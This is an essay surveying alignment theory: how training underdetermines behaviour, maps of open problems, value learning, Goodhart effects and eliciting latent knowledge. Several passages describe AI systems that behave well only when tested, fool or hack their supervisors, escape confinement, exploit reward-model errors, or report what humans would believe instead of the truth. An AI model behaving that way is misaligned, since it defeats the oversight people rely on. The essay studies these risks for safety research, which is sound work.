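# Alignment theory as a research programme: its main open problems and how small groups choose among them

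## What alignment theory is and how the field is organised

Alignment theory is the search for general mathematical or conceptual reasons why an AI system would or would not pursue the goals its makers intend. A system counts as aligned if it pursues those goals, or its users' goals, even in situations that were not part of its training. Theorists work by argument, proof and small experiments. They are most concerned with superintelligent AI systems, which do not exist yet and would be more capable than the people who would have to supervise them. Much of the field's vocabulary is older than today's language models, and researchers disagree about how much of it still applies.

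### How training works and what it leaves open

A modern AI system is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers inside it (its parameters). In a language model the input is a stretch of text, and the output is a probability for each possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. The parameters start out random. To improve them, developers pick a loss, which is a single number for how badly the network is doing. In pretraining, the first stage, the loss is small when the network gave a high probability to the token that really came next:

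L(θ) = −(1/N) · Σ log p_θ(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})

Here θ stands for all the parameters, x_t for the token at position t, and N for the number of tokens in the text. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, calculates whether slightly increasing or decreasing each parameter would lower the loss, adjusts each one slightly in that direction, and repeats this across trillions of tokens. Programmers do not write the rules that the finished network uses to choose words.

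A pretrained network only continues text until fine-tuning, a later round of training, turns it into an assistant. Developers show it good answers to imitate and then usually apply reinforcement learning. The network produces an answer and receives a numerical reward, and gradient descent makes well-rewarded answers more probable. The reward can come from a program, such as one that checks whether code passes its tests, or from people. The second method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, and *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* describes it as training on raters' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. According to the essay, it works pretty well for current models but will probably fail for superhuman ones, because people will not be able to supervise those reliably.

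Another difficulty would remain even if the raters never made a mistake in training. If two networks f and g give the same output on every training input, they receive the same loss and the same reward, however differently they behave on other inputs. Suppose f answers questions truthfully and g gives whatever answer a human rater would believe. They agree on questions that the raters can judge but differ on questions beyond the raters' competence, which are the ones for which somebody might want a superhuman system. Which of the two networks training produces depends on the architecture, the random starting point and the tendencies of gradient descent, and nobody can yet predict the result from these.

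Testing only partly closes the gap. Testing on held-out data shows a developer how the system performs on more inputs of the same kind. But a very capable system in use would meet different kinds of situations, including some that no test could safely offer, such as chances to mislead its operators or copy itself elsewhere. A system that can recognise a test might also behave well only because it is being tested. A good record in training is therefore weak evidence about the cases that matter most, although this does not prove that such a system would misbehave. Alignment theory looks for better evidence about those cases.

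### Theory and the larger empirical field around it

Most safety researchers instead work on the same gap by measuring and adjusting existing models. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, the third in an annual series, calls the largest such line of work "iterative alignment". Companies doing this work nudge a model's behaviour by optimising its outputs. The review estimates that more than 500 people work on it "in some sense", compared with one to ten on most lines of theory.

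The survey also gives a long list of assumptions that an iterative aligner has to make. Among them are that progress will be smooth, that the model will learn roughly human concepts, that training will not produce an inner optimiser with its own aims, that deception will be hard at the first attempt, and that tuning for what people want will also remove what they do not want. Someone who works on current models can take these assumptions for granted and test how well the approach works, while a theorist takes one of them and asks under what conditions it is true.

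The two kinds of work also differ in how they can be checked. Other researchers can rerun an experiment. For conceptual work, *Can we safely automate alignment research?* points out that the main check is people thinking about it, and calls this a comparatively underpowered way to evaluate anything. The boundary between the two kinds is also blurry. Arb Research's "Theory" heading covers agent foundations (the study of what agents, goals and rational choice are), corrigibility, ontology and proofs about training in the limit. Debate, a scheme in which AI systems argue before a judge, is listed under another heading, although much of it is complexity theory. Work that applies singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics, to neural networks is also listed outside "Theory".

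In June 2026, a short forum post by Chi Nguyen and Peter Barnett, *PSA* (2026), started a dispute about the size of the field. They wrote that most people in AI safety do not work on aligning superintelligent AI. They listed those who do: the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which pursues a research bet by the computer scientist Paul Christiano; probably Sequent, a group announced the day before; and some scattered people at universities or on their own. The rest, they wrote, do indirect work such as capability evaluations, policy and control (getting useful work out of a model while assuming that it may be hostile).

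*PSA* originally claimed in its title that almost nobody was working on alignment. It now claims only that almost nobody is *directly* working on *superintelligent* alignment. The authors called the first title unnecessarily provocative. They also added parts of Google DeepMind and a line of question marks to their list, and noted that neither of them works on alignment either.

The most important reply, which another participant attributes to Christiano, gave the number of people doing "direct alignment work" as "probably a few hundred". This included research on supervising stronger models, how training generalises, the inner workings of networks, and attacking models to find bad behaviour. Christiano agreed that far more effort goes into incremental improvement than into methods meant to work at any level of capability, and that the field underrates such methods. But he disagreed that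 incremental work falls outside alignment, because a growing number of people plan to align slightly superhuman systems first and use those to help align the next ones.

Other commenters questioned where the boundary was drawn. One asked why ARC's speculative attempt to explain neural networks should count when more conventional work on explaining them should not. Another distinguished methods meant to work at every level of capability from methods that need to work only for the first superintelligent systems, and noted that debate, which Nguyen and Barnett had included, does not meet the first, stricter standard.

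The figures are compatible because they cover different ranges of work. Only a handful of small groups work on methods meant to scale indefinitely. Including research likely to help with more powerful models gives Christiano's few hundred, and adding the teams that tune commercial products brings the total past Arb Research's 500. The parties disagree about whether techniques that work now will keep working, and forecasting this is a large part of what theory is supposed to do.

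### Two maps of the open problems

The theoretical work divides fairly well into six questions. What should a system aim at, given that people disagree and cannot fully state their own values? How can anyone specify that target inside a model whose ontology (the concepts it uses to represent the world) may differ from ours? What goals does training produce in a system? Will a system with goals let people correct it or switch it off (a property called corrigibility)? What is an agent, if it is part of the world it reasons about? And how would anyone know whether the answers were good enough?

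The field has no agreed list of problems under these questions. Arb Research's reviewers use thirteen "orthodox problems". Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) adapts these from a 2023 list by the researcher David Dalrymple (davidad), and describes them as noncanonical and as the core challenges according to one particular view of the field.

Gunnar Zarncke drew a second map later in 2026, in response to the claim that almost nobody was working on the problem. It is a large table with research agendas as rows and open problems as columns, and each cell shows whether the evidence an agenda has produced is conceptual, theoretical, simulated, practical or empirical. Neither map is organised by the six questions, so comparing their entries takes some judgement.

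| Question | Orthodox problems in the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety (number of agendas) | Zarncke's columns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What to aim at | Value is fragile and hard to specify (24); humanlike minds are not necessarily safe (3) | Value learning; value referents (whom or what values apply to); extrapolated volition (what people would want after further reflection) |
| How to refer to it | No separate entry | Grounding drift (concepts that an audit relies on stop matching the world) |
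| What training produces | Goals misgeneralise in new situations (29); instrumental convergence, the pull of most goals towards self-preservation and resources (8) | Inner alignment |
| Whether it can be corrected | Corrigibility is anti-natural (6) | Corrigibility; audit independence |
| What an agent is | No separate entry | Embedded agency; tiling (trust in a successor one cannot fully verify); acausal coordination (coordination without communication) |
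| How one would know | Superintelligence can fool human supervisors (26) or hack software ones (13); a confined system might escape (8) | Successor gaming (a successor built to pass every check); deployment safety |
| Outside the six | Three problems about "pivotal processes", large-scale actions to prevent catastrophe (1, 0 and 4); someone else deploys first (3); humans cannot bargain with a superintelligence as equals (3) | Goodhart selection (competition favours systems that merely score well on a proxy) |

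The clearest disagreement is in the bottom row. Davidad's list treats strategy and fairness as core problems, several of which would remain open even with a perfect alignment method if a careless rival built advanced AI first. Zarncke starts from the narrower question of what would have to be true for a safety certificate to mean anything, and only one of his thirteen columns deals with society at large.

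The maps also differ on agency. Three of Zarncke's columns concern it, but none of the orthodox problems does. Arb Research does cover tiling, but as a means of addressing three other problems (values, corrigibility and misgeneralisation), whereas Zarncke's map treats such research as an end in itself.

This affects which problems look neglected, so a newcomer looking for a gap to fill would find different ones on different maps. Goal misgeneralisation, in which a system competently pursues a goal that only coincided with the intended one in training, has the most agendas in the orthodox list but no column of its own in Zarncke's table. His nearest entry, inner alignment, is mainly about a system that hides what it can do, and a system that had learnt the wrong goal would fall partly under value learning. Values have 24 agendas on one map, but value referents and extrapolated volition are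 among the four columns that Zarncke singles out as nearly empty, along with tiling and acausal coordination.

Neither set of counts is very reliable. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Methodology* explains that the reviewers recorded their best guess about which problems an agenda would affect if it succeeded, and that an agenda may be anything from one tightly run project to a vast field without a leader. They spent about two hours on each entry. The thirteen counts add up to 128 for roughly 70 agendas, so many agendas are counted more than once. Zarncke acknowledges that an empty cell in his table may mean that a problem is neglected, that it has gone away, or that he made a mistake. His own project has an entry in every column, and he advises readers to treat that row as advertising.

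Zarncke tried to reduce each open problem on his map to a proposition that is either true or false, which he calls a bridge, and to work out which bridges depend on which. If he has the dependencies right, progress on some problems would unblock others. The first version of the map showed extrapolated volition as a separate route around five other problems, but after criticism he had dropped that idea by late August 2026. He warned from the start that the logical order of the problems need not be the order in which to research them.

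The criticism was aimed at the formal part of the work, which Zarncke wrote with an AI model's help in Lean, a language in which a computer checks proofs. His worked example was debate. One theorem states that if the judge is right about the elementary claims, the debate reaches the correct verdict on any claim built from them with "and", "or" and "not". Another gives an example of a false claim that a mistaken judge certifies as true. Zarncke argued from this that the judge's integrity needs a bridge of its own.

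A reader who went through the code objected that a judge who can settle every elementary claim can quickly evaluate the whole formula without debaters. The second theorem is a single example in which a wrong judge produces a wrong result, and a third, with "debate" in its name, reduces to inequalities between integers. The reader also disliked how often the code declared axioms, and doubted that the method yields meaningful propositions at all.

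Zarncke conceded most of this. He wrote that the debate lemma restates a finite game and settles nothing about alignment, and that the third theorem has a misleading name. He maintained that the small example still refutes the claim that debate certifies truth unconditionally, and that his treatment of other problems, including shutdown, is more complete. Most of the axioms are the bridges, which he offers as hypotheses for others to check. This limits what the Lean code can do for the map. For instance, the bridge for corrigibility is the hypothesis that any system with "correction integrity" preserves the process by which people correct it. Lean can confirm what follows from that hypothesis, but not whether it is true of any real system or uses the right terms, so the table is more useful as a list of questions than as a partial proof.

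### One research programme or several

The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos offered a way to describe a field whose members agree on the danger but on little else. In a 1970 essay, he argued that scientists should judge a whole research programme, a series of theories with a common core, rather than each theory alone. Members of a programme refuse to give up its core assumptions. When a prediction fails, they revise a surrounding belt of other assumptions instead. They also share a heuristic, a way of choosing the next problem.

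Newtonian astronomy is the standard illustration. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers kept the law of gravitation and proposed an unseen planet. Urbain Le Verrier calculated its position, and in 1846 observers found Neptune close to that spot. Lakatos called a programme progressive when its revisions predict new facts and some of those predictions come true, and degenerating when its revisions only explain away what has already gone wrong. Le Verrier later proposed another planet, Vulcan, to explain irregularities in Mercury's orbit, but nobody ever found it.

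Most alignment theorists roughly agree that a capable system will not necessarily have good aims, that its behaviour in training does not fully determine its behaviour afterwards, and that the first serious error with a powerful enough system may leave no chance to try again. A commenter on *PSA* drew a harsh conclusion from the third belief, arguing that experimenting on superintelligence requires first building the thing that kills us, so theory is the better bet even though it will probably fail.

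The heuristics have much less in common. According to Arb Research, agent foundations researchers look for impossibility results and necessary conditions that apply to any optimising system, however it is built. ARC, in its work on "heuristic explanations", tries to predict the behaviour of particular neural networks from their structure. Researchers working on asymptotic guarantees, centred on the UK's AI Security Institute, try to prove that a training process meets its specification given enough data, time and capacity. A result in one of these areas seldom helps researchers in another decide what to do next. Some neighbouring groups reject part of the framework. The "aligning to context" agenda, for example, is based on the view that many classical alignment problems stem from a mistake about what kind of thing human values are. By Lakatos's criteria, these are several research programmes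 that share a concern.

The distinction matters for the most common criticism of theory. Another commenter on *PSA* thought theory was in a slump because it had assumed that general AI would require deep insight into intelligence, whereas developers had reached it through computing power, data and trial and error. If that assumption is in a programme's core, its failure severely damages the programme. It is close to the core of any programme that set out to understand intelligence first, but ARC never depended on it. People replying in the same thread noted that many theorists had long expected language models to scale, and that ARC means to apply its methods to those models.

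It is harder to say whether any of the programmes is progressive, because a theorem is not itself a prediction. Arb Research's list of the year's work in agent foundations includes an essay by Alex Altair titled *Agent foundations: not really math, not really science*. A degenerating programme would be fairly easy to recognise, because each time current models behaved better than its theorists had expected, they would say the danger lay in the next, more capable generation. Evidence of progress would have to be a prediction about real systems, made in advance. ARC has set itself a similar target, which is to estimate properties of a network's outputs from its structure at least as accurately as one could by running the network on many samples.

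## Values: why behaviour does not reveal what people want

The first of the six questions is what a capable system should aim at. One answer is to let the system find out by watching people. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the branch of machine learning that attempts this. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and searches for behaviour that earns it, whereas IRL starts with behaviour and searches for a reward that would explain it.

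In the usual formal setting, a person moves between states s by taking actions a. A reward function R assigns a number R(s, a, s′) to each step from s to a next state s′, and a policy π assigns an action to every state. To infer R from π, an IRL algorithm also needs a behavioural model, an assumption about how people act on what they want. Early algorithms used a model in which people act optimally. Many later ones use "Boltzmann rationality", in which the probability of an action is proportional to exp(β × its value), so people make serious mistakes less often than minor ones.

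Even with the right model of how people act on what they want, their behaviour leaves some ambiguity about what they want. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every possible behaviour optimal. The ambiguity is greater if the behavioural model is unknown.

### One choice, several explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treated a person as a pair: a reward R and a planner p, which is any function that turns rewards into policies. A pair explains the person's behaviour if p(R) = π. Suppose that someone who is offered cake or fruit takes the cake. At least four pairs explain this:

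| Planner | Reward for cake | Reward for fruit | Predicted choice | What a helper maximising this reward would bring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rational: takes the option with the higher reward | 1 | 0 | Cake | Cake |
| Anti-rational: takes the option with the lower reward | −1 | 0 | Cake | Fruit |
| Indifferent: takes cake whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Cake | Either |
| Weak-willed: adds 2 to the reward of anything sweet | 0 | 1 | Cake | Fruit |

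The first three are Armstrong and Mindermann's "degenerate" pairs, reduced to one decision. The fourth is the kind of explanation a friend might give. Watching the person for longer does not help, because the same constructions work for a policy that covers a whole lifetime. Asking does not help either, at least within this framework, because if the person later says they regret the cake, that remark is one more action for each planner to reproduce.

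Scientists often deal with this sort of problem by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. Any such program can also output the policy in one more step, by applying the planner to the reward, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. But a program that outputs the policy needs only a few extra lines to output any of the three degenerate pairs, so they are among the simplest explanations. The program for the pair (−p, −R) is also only a couple of minus signs longer than the program for the true pair (p, R). A helper that gave those two pairs equal weight would calculate an expected reward of zero for every action.

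This result is proven, provided that the programming language can express such basic steps briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the reasonable explanation is more complex than the degenerate ones. They argue that a reasonable pair must contain a lot of detail about human bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and a full account of the planner would have to explain why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The conjecture is plausible, but the case against simplicity does not depend on it, because a rule that cannot distinguish R from −R is useless as the only guide to what people want.

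People can read one another's wishes, and they often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about what counts as roughly rational, which nobody could have learnt from observation alone. A designer therefore has to supply some. Ruling out anti-rational planners is fairly easy, but choosing between the first and last rows of the table is much harder, because the designer must decide whether wanting cake at the moment of choice is a preference or a lapse.

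### Which ambiguities matter

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out what would remain ambiguous about the reward even if the designers had the correct behavioural model and unlimited data. They describe this ambiguity as the set of transformations that change the reward without changing the data. Two of these transformations matter most.

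Potential shaping picks any function Φ of the state and replaces R with

R₂(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, is the rate at which the person discounts the future. This pays a bonus for entering some states and takes it back on leaving them. Over an endless sequence of steps the extra terms cancel except for −Φ of the starting state, so the ranking of plans from that state stays the same. The other transformation, which Skalse and colleagues call S′-redistribution, moves reward between the possible outcomes of one action while keeping the action's expected reward constant.

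| Data, in unlimited quantity | Changes to the reward that the data cannot reveal |
| --- | --- |
| A policy that includes every optimal action | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| A Boltzmann-rational policy | Potential shaping and S′-redistribution |
| Error-free comparisons of all possible stretches of behaviour | Multiplying all rewards by a positive number, changing the reward for impossible steps and, in some environments, other changes that preserve order |
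| The same comparisons with Boltzmann-distributed mistakes | Changing the reward for impossible steps |

Raters who make mistakes reveal more about their preferences than raters who never do, because the frequency of their mistakes shows how far apart two options are in value, while error-free answers show only which option ranks higher. This holds only if the mistakes have exactly the assumed form.

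Ambiguity is harmless when every reward that fits the data leads to the same result in use. If f(R) is the data that a reward R would produce and g(R) is what one wants to compute from R, the condition is that f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂). Most of the data sources that Skalse and colleagues studied meet this condition if the aim is to find an optimal policy for the environment in which the data arose. Error-free comparisons do not, because a ranking of outcomes does not determine whether a gamble is worth taking.

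The guarantee can fail when the environment changes, and alignment is largely about situations that differ from those in training. Suppose that an action leads to outcome x or outcome y with equal probability, that each is worth 1 to the person, and that doing nothing is worth 0. A learnt reward of 11 for x and −9 for y has the same average, so it fits the person's behaviour equally well. If the action later always leads to y, it is still worth 1 to the person, but a machine using the learnt reward will not take it. Skalse and colleagues proved more generally that if S′-redistribution cannot be detected from the data, then for every action whose consequences have changed, the learnt reward's expected value could be any number. The theorem applies only to rewards that depend on the next state.

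The behavioural model will also be wrong to some degree. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, observe that a complete account of how preferences produce behaviour would settle many of the main questions of cognitive science. Most algorithms assume, for example, that people discount the future exponentially, although much research suggests that hyperbolic discounting describes people better. Skalse and Abate therefore ask how much error an inference can tolerate. The problem may be manageable if a mostly accurate model guarantees a mostly accurate reward, but it may be insurmountable in practice if a slight error in the model can cause a large error in the reward. A 2021 experimental study they cite found that wrong models led to large errors, which shrank as the models improved.

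### Bringing the person into the problem

The approaches described so far only observe the person. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead defines a game between a human and a robot, usually called CIRL or an assistance game. Both players receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where s is the state, a_H and a_R are the human's and robot's actions, and θ is what the human values. Only the human knows θ. The robot starts with a probability distribution over θ and updates it as the human acts.

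In their example, a human and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The human makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49. A human who ignored the robot would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1. A robot that expected this would infer only that θ is below 0.5 and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human loses 0.02 on the first two items but gains 4.1 on the robot's. In the optimal solution, the human makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92.

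A person who knows that a machine is learning from them has a reason to teach it, and inverse reinforcement learning algorithms that assume the person isn't teaching will infer the wrong preferences from their behaviour. The machine has a reason to ask questions, because it is uncertain about the person's preferences and its payoff depends on those, not on the person's approval. The off-switch game, a model of whether a machine would let people turn it off, relies on the same uncertainty.

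CIRL does not refute Armstrong and Mindermann, however, because it builds in the assumptions that they say somebody must supply. The human knows θ, which never changes, and both players start from the same prior distribution. The optimal solution also requires each player to know how the other will interpret every action. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that programming both parties with a shared strategy is infeasible in practice. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) drops the requirement that the human be rational, but the robot still has to interpret human actions through some model of how people choose.

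For several years the more pressing objection was that nobody could solve assistance games beyond toy cases with around ten possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help build houses in a Minecraft-like world with about 10^400 possible goals. A standard reinforcement learning method had failed there because most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong, so it learnt to do almost nothing. AssistanceZero trains a network to predict the human's next actions and the reward, then uses those predictions to plan. Working with a simulated human on unfamiliar houses, it raised the completed share of the house from 70.8 to 79.8 per cent and cut the human's building actions from about 200 to 158. Real participants also needed significantly fewer actions and rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human assistant.

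*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) identifies a class of assistance games in which the human can reveal the goal in a single move. The human chooses between actions that would serve the task equally well, and the robot treats the choice as a signal of the goal. Standard methods miss this signal because they consider only how well an action serves the task.

These results show that assistance games are more tractable than critics had thought, but we learn less from them about the original difficulty. The Minecraft builder could see a blueprint, and correctness was measured by counting blocks, so the assistant had a definite θ to find. People who are unsure what they want from their careers or governments have no blueprint, and a model trained to imitate their choices would also imitate their mistakes.

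### When a nearly correct reward is dangerous

Even if the learnt reward is wrong only slightly or rarely, the results could be catastrophic. The Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety lists this danger from small errors in specifying values as its first orthodox problem. Whether such errors lead to catastrophe depends on what happens when a system optimises the faulty reward very hard. According to Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target.

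Suppose an automatic grader scores 10,000 draft answers, of which 1,000 are good (worth 10 points each) and the rest are worthless. It gives each draft its true value, except that a glitch adds between 100 and a million points to 1 per cent of the good drafts and 1 per cent of the bad ones. A draft picked at random is worth 1 point on average. Keeping every draft that scores at least 10 leaves 1,090, including all the good ones, with an average true value of about 9.2. But the top 100 are exactly the drafts with glitches, and only ten of them are good, so their average true value is 1. Keeping fewer drafts will not reliably raise it. If the glitches occurred only in bad drafts, perhaps because the padding that triggers them displaces substance, the top 100 would all be worthless.

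In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) write the measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the true goal and ξ is an error independent of it. They then examine the correlation between M and G among the options with the highest M. This correlation depends on the tail of ξ, or how quickly large errors become rare. If the goal and the error both follow normal distributions, the correlation falls towards zero extremely slowly, and moderate selection is safe. If the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the correlation eventually becomes negative, and further selection does harm. For thick-tailed errors, they suggest as a rough limit that a measure with an overall correlation of 0.9 with the goal should not be used to select more narrowly than the top 49 per cent. Picking the top 1 per cent safely would take a correlation of 0.99995.

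Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, applied similar reasoning to reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers usually add a penalty for KL divergence, a measure of how far the trained model's behaviour has moved from the original model's. They proved that this penalty does not protect against heavy-tailed error, whose extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential curve. If some outputs have an enormous reward t, producing them with probability c/t adds about c to the average reward, and the penalty shrinks to nothing as t grows. A model can therefore get an arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the original model. If the error is light-tailed and independent of true value, however, relaxing the penalty makes the true value as large as one likes, provided that it has no upper limit.

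Kwa and colleagues also tested two open reward models, the larger with 7 billion parameters, and found the distribution of rewards consistent with light tails, although one of the tests was ambiguous. This is mildly reassuring about those models, but it is weaker evidence about the theorem's other condition, independence, which they think real systems violate. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) report that dependence between goal and error does not change the nature of the effect when both have light tails. That cannot hold for every kind of dependence, since if the goal is G, an error of −2G would turn the measure into −G. A system that searches for outputs its grader overrates will tend to create harmful dependence, so I would not put much weight on the light-tailed results for a very capable optimiser.

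### What a system should learn

All these results assume that there is something definite to learn, but theorists disagree about what it is. The simplest candidate is people's present preferences. These have the great advantage that people can object if a system gets their wishes wrong, and nobody else has to decide what would be good for them. But present preferences are often unstable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that changing the order of questions changes how people describe their own values. A system can also alter the preferences it is supposed to serve. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommender whose suggestions gradually changed its user's tastes, and even in this basic setting, optimising the measure harder eventually harmed the goal.

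Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first alignment theorists, proposed a different target in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). In his example, Fred wants box A because he believes it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would satisfy his stated preference but frustrate the wish behind it. Yudkowsky extended this idea to humanity as a whole, proposing that a system should work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be, and act where those extrapolated wishes agree. Unlike a proposal that fixed present preferences in place, this would avoid making one generation's moral mistakes permanent.

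Fred's case is unusually easy because one fact settles it. On larger questions, the same person might arrive at different values depending on which facts they learn first, whom they talk to and which of their wishes about themselves take priority. Different people's extrapolated wishes might also agree on very little. And since nobody has observed an extrapolated preference, there is no direct way to test whether a system has found the right one.

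In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll and colleagues reject preferences as the basic target of alignment. They argue that a utility function cannot capture the content of human values, some of which people may be unable to rank against each other. They also argue that rationality does not require maximising expected utility. They propose that AI systems follow normative standards suited to their social roles, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and that the people affected negotiate these standards. For example, a good accountant does not simply maximise a client's satisfaction, and people with very different values can agree on what accountants should do. Such standards are also public, so outsiders can check whether a system meets them.

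Roles give less guidance where there is no established practice, though, and no profession has standards for an adviser far more capable than everyone it advises. Existing norms can be unjust, and the powerful may dominate any negotiation over new ones. The approach also still requires inferring rules from behaviour. Many different rules fit the same record of good professional conduct, and they may give different answers in a case that no professional has faced.

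One can state the open question in a form that covers all three targets. Let v be a complete version of the target, which scores every policy from 0 (the worst possible) to 1 (the best). Let D be all the evidence that developers can collect, A their assumptions about how that evidence relates to the target, and C(D, A) the set of targets that fit both. The question is which assumptions A would guarantee a policy π such that

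1 − v(π) ≤ ε for every v in C(D, A)

with ε small, in every environment where the system will operate, and even if A is only approximately true. With no assumptions at all, ε cannot be less than 1/2. Armstrong and Mindermann's construction leaves both a target and its exact opposite in the set, and any policy's shortfalls on those two add up to 1. People who favour different targets would also have to be able to accept the same A, or else agree on some way to choose between their versions of it.

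## Concepts: how to refer to what people care about inside a learned model

Even if everyone agreed on what a system should aim at, its developers would still have to express that aim in terms the system uses. People care about friends, forests and whether strangers are happy. Nobody chooses the internal quantities a neural network uses to represent the world, because training keeps whatever helps to lower its loss. If the network's concepts do not match ours, an instruction that is clear to a person could refer to the wrong thing inside the network, or to nothing.

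### The pointers problem

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, named this difficulty in *The Pointers Problem* (2020). His argument is about latent variables, quantities that a model infers rather than observes directly. For example, we infer a tree from the light that reaches our eyes. Most of what people value is latent in this sense, including the happiness of people they will never meet.

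Let Z stand for the latent variables in a person's model of the world, M_H, and let u(Z) be the value the person puts on each state of them. When the person chooses an action a, the best they can do is maximise an estimate:

E[u(Z) | a, M_H]

A helper should care about u(Z) itself, because people want others to be happy and not merely to look happy. But the helper has its own model, M_A, with different variables W. It needs a translation φ, with Z = φ(W), so that it can maximise

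E[u(φ(W)) | a, M_A]

The pointers problem is to say when such a translation exists and which one is right. The person's behaviour is little help. If nothing I do affects a certain stranger, my choices cannot show how much I value their happiness, even if I reason perfectly.

Wentworth considers two ways of avoiding the translation. In the first, a machine asks people to rank pictures of possible futures. People will rank a future low if they see news reports of mass graves in it, so the machine may learn to prefer killings that stay out of the news. In the second, the machine asks people to rank its possible actions. They must then predict the consequences with their own model, which is worse than the machine's and may lack the concepts needed to represent some of the actions, just as premodern people had no concept of genetic engineering. A helper that adopts the person's model inherits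 its mistakes, but u may be undefined outside that model. For example, if someone values the happiness of ghosts and there are no ghosts, it is unclear what a helper should do.

The problem is more awkward when a concept refers to something real but later turns out to cover several things that can occur separately. For most of history, a person's heartbeat, breathing and brain function stopped within minutes of one another, so "keep the patient alive" covered all three. Then mechanical ventilators began to sustain heartbeat and breathing in patients whose brains had permanently stopped working, and in 1968 a committee at Harvard Medical School proposed counting such patients as dead. Earlier uses of the word "dead" could not have settled whether they were, because any two definitions that differed only on such patients would have agreed on almost every previous case. A very capable system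 would probably find many more such distinctions, and a goal written in the old vocabulary would be undefined wherever they mattered.

Wentworth thinks some concepts are less fragile. Trees form a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, so an alien with a very different model of the world could still notice that examining one tree reveals something about others. This gives some hope that a translation often exists. Developers would still have to find it inside a particular network and make the system's goal depend on it.

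### Eliciting latent knowledge

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) turned the search for a translation into a training problem. In its example, an AI system protects a diamond in a vault. One network, the predictor, takes a proposed sequence of actions and predicts what the vault's cameras will show. A planning algorithm searches for actions whose predicted footage looks good to people. But the footage also looks good if a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the cameras. To predict that footage correctly, the predictor may well have to represent the theft internally. The developers therefore want to train a second component, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?"

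Let s be the predictor's internal state, v(s) the footage it predicts, and q a question. The developers want a direct translator, which gives the answer to q that s implies. They may instead get a human simulator, which answers q as a person would after watching v(s).

| What happens | What the footage shows | Direct translator | Human simulator | Answer from a person watching |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
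| The diamond stays in place | Diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | Empty stand | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it and puts a picture in front of the camera | Diamond | No | Yes | Yes, wrongly |

The two reporters have the same loss on cases that people can judge (the first two rows), as do the truthful and the merely believable networks in the first section. If a case like the one in the third row gets into the training data, its label will be wrong, and training will favour the simulator.

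The developers could stage some thefts themselves, so that they knew the right answer when the footage was misleading. This would eliminate a reporter that simulates an ordinary viewer, but not one that simulates a person who knows everything the developers knew when they wrote the labels. That reporter fits every label they could produce, whatever sensors and assistants they use, and it still fails on a theft that would deceive them too. Preferring the simpler reporter could also fail. If the predictor's concepts are very unlike ours, a translator might have to be long and complicated, while the predictor may already contain a good model of people that a simulator could reuse. Armstrong and Mindermann's result about preferences similarly shows that the simplest explanation of the data need not be the one people want.

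None of this shows that a real network would learn the simulator, but Christiano, Cotra and Xu, working at ARC, were looking for methods that hold up in the worst case. They described their main contribution as a set of possible approaches and a more precise account of why the problem seems difficult.

The problem is also narrower than the full pointers problem. In the discussion of *ARC's first technical report*, Cotra explained that the thief may use technology no human could understand, as long as people can understand that the diamond is gone. The case of patients on ventilators would fall outside the problem's scope, because people disagreed about the question itself. ARC later looked for ways to detect when a network had made a familiar-looking prediction for an unfamiliar reason, and *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* introduces that approach with the same diamond example.

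### Natural latents

Wentworth's own approach starts from the natural abstraction hypothesis. As Wentworth states it, most human concepts summarise the information about one part of the world that is relevant far away from it, and a wide range of minds would converge on approximately the same summaries. This is an empirical claim, so a mathematical proof can't establish it. But in *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) proved a theorem about when one mind's concepts must be translatable into another's.

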